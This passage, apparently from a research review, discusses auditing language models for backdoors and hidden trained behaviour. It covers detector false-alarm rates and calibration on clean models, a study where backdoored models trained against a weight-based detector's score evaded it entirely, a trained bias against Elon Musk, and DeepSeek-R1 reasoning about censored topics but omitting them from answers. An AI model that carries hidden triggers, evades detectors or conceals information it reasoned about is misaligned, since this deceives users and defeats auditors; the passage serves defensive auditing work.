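False alarms also accumulate when a detector judges prompts one at a time, so one flagged prompt is not enough to show that a model has a backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector catches 99.3% of prompts with a trigger when it is allowed to flag 5% of clean ones. If its errors are independent, an auditor who tries 20 clean prompts has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *LoRAScan* (2026) uses a stricter threshold, which about one clean prompt in 1,000 should exceed, but an auditor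 who tries 1,000 clean prompts still has a 63% chance of a false alarm.

Asking the model about its training doesn't avoid the problem. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model wrongly said yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, including whether it was trained to underperform on certain tests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly said yes to 6. Three other ordinary models made no such errors.

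### Setting the threshold on clean models

To know how often a test raises false alarms, an auditor has to run it on models known to be clean. The auditor first chooses a score, such as the entropy lost on the suspicious topic minus the entropy lost on control topics, and then sets a threshold that only an acceptable share of clean models exceed. With 200 clean models and an acceptable rate of 1%, the threshold lies between the second and third highest scores. The auditor should then check the rate on a separate group of clean models, because the threshold was chosen to produce that rate on the first group.

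Confirming a very low false-alarm rate requires testing many clean models. In the example with one manipulated model in 1,000, half of all alarms would be right only if the test flagged about 0.09% of clean models. Even if a test flags none of n clean models, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, so confirming 0.09% would take more than 3,000 clean models. Cacioli found no false alarms from an entropy cutoff in four checks with harmless prompts that listed real options, but that result is compatible with a true rate of around 50%.

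The clean models also have to resemble the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for trigger words in the weight changes from fine-tuning, using clean fine-tuned models as a baseline. The method flagged two of six other clean models that had been trained at a different learning rate. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical overall size eliminated these false positives, and the method still detected every backdoor. Entropy tests probably need a similar adjustment, since Liu's single-cluster rates ranged from 0.5% to 28.5% in post-trained models that nobody suspects.

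Calibration does not protect against an attacker who knows the test. Khilar also trained backdoored models with a penalty on the score the method uses. The method then failed to identify the trigger in any of these models, although the backdoors worked every time.

A literature search found no study that compares the entropy of unintended and deliberate narrowing under matched conditions. Cacioli's harmless prompts come closest, but they test the effect of instructions rather than training. A fair experiment would start from one checkpoint and narrow some copies by ordinary preference training and others with examples chosen to teach a particular answer. It would then pair copies from the two groups that have the same entropy on the affected questions, and check whether they differ in other ways, such as in their entropy on neighbouring topics. The *ToxScreen* models and their clean controls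 would be a good starting point.

### An answer chosen by the developer

A developer can train a model to give one answer without using a trigger, by adding enough examples of that answer to the ordinary fine-tuning data or by telling raters to prefer it. Other behaviours are trained the same way, so the method leaves no distinctive mark. Every released version may also have the trained answer, in which case there is no version without it to compare against.

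One group of *ToxScreen* models comes close to this case. Hughes and colleagues trained them to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special phrase in the prompt. The strongest version of each of six models wrote negatively about him in 55–100% of relevant responses. An auditor who doesn't already suspect a bias about Musk has little chance of noticing it.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to comment on each. The model returned an error or an empty reply for 12 topics. For another 72, about 11%, its reasoning mentioned keywords from the topic but its final answer contained none of them. This did not happen with any of 20 topics unrelated to China.

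Comparing the reasoning with the answer is a useful check because it shows that the model included the subject in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer, which ignorance can't explain. The comparison with the control group is weaker. If answers on 11% of all topics omitted the keywords for some innocent reason, a group of 20 topics would still show no cases about 10% of the time. The sensitive prompts also named China and the control prompts didn't, so harmless Chinese topics would have made a better control. Qiu and colleagues did find a significant difference on a finer measure, the share of keywords from the reasoning that also appeared in the answer.

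The audit by Qiu and colleagues doesn't establish whether the material is missing because of the training text, deliberate fine-tuning or a filter applied afterwards. Four of the errors carried the message "Content Exists Risk", which points to a deliberately built filter. For the 72 evasive answers, the best evidence of intent comes from outside the model. Chinese regulations require AI services to conform with state ideology, so the developer had a strong reason to train the model to evade. The audit did not measure entropy, and a low value would have added little, since a model can avoid a subject in either repetitive or varied wording.

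Whether a change was planned depends on what people asked for, as Bulut's experiment shows. The language model that reviewed the weight changes also read a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored versions when the brief didn't mention redirecting web requests, but only one of the 47 when the brief said the redirect was intended. Bulut assumes that the brief is accurate. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually has no brief and would need the training data, the instructions to raters or the developer's internal records instead.
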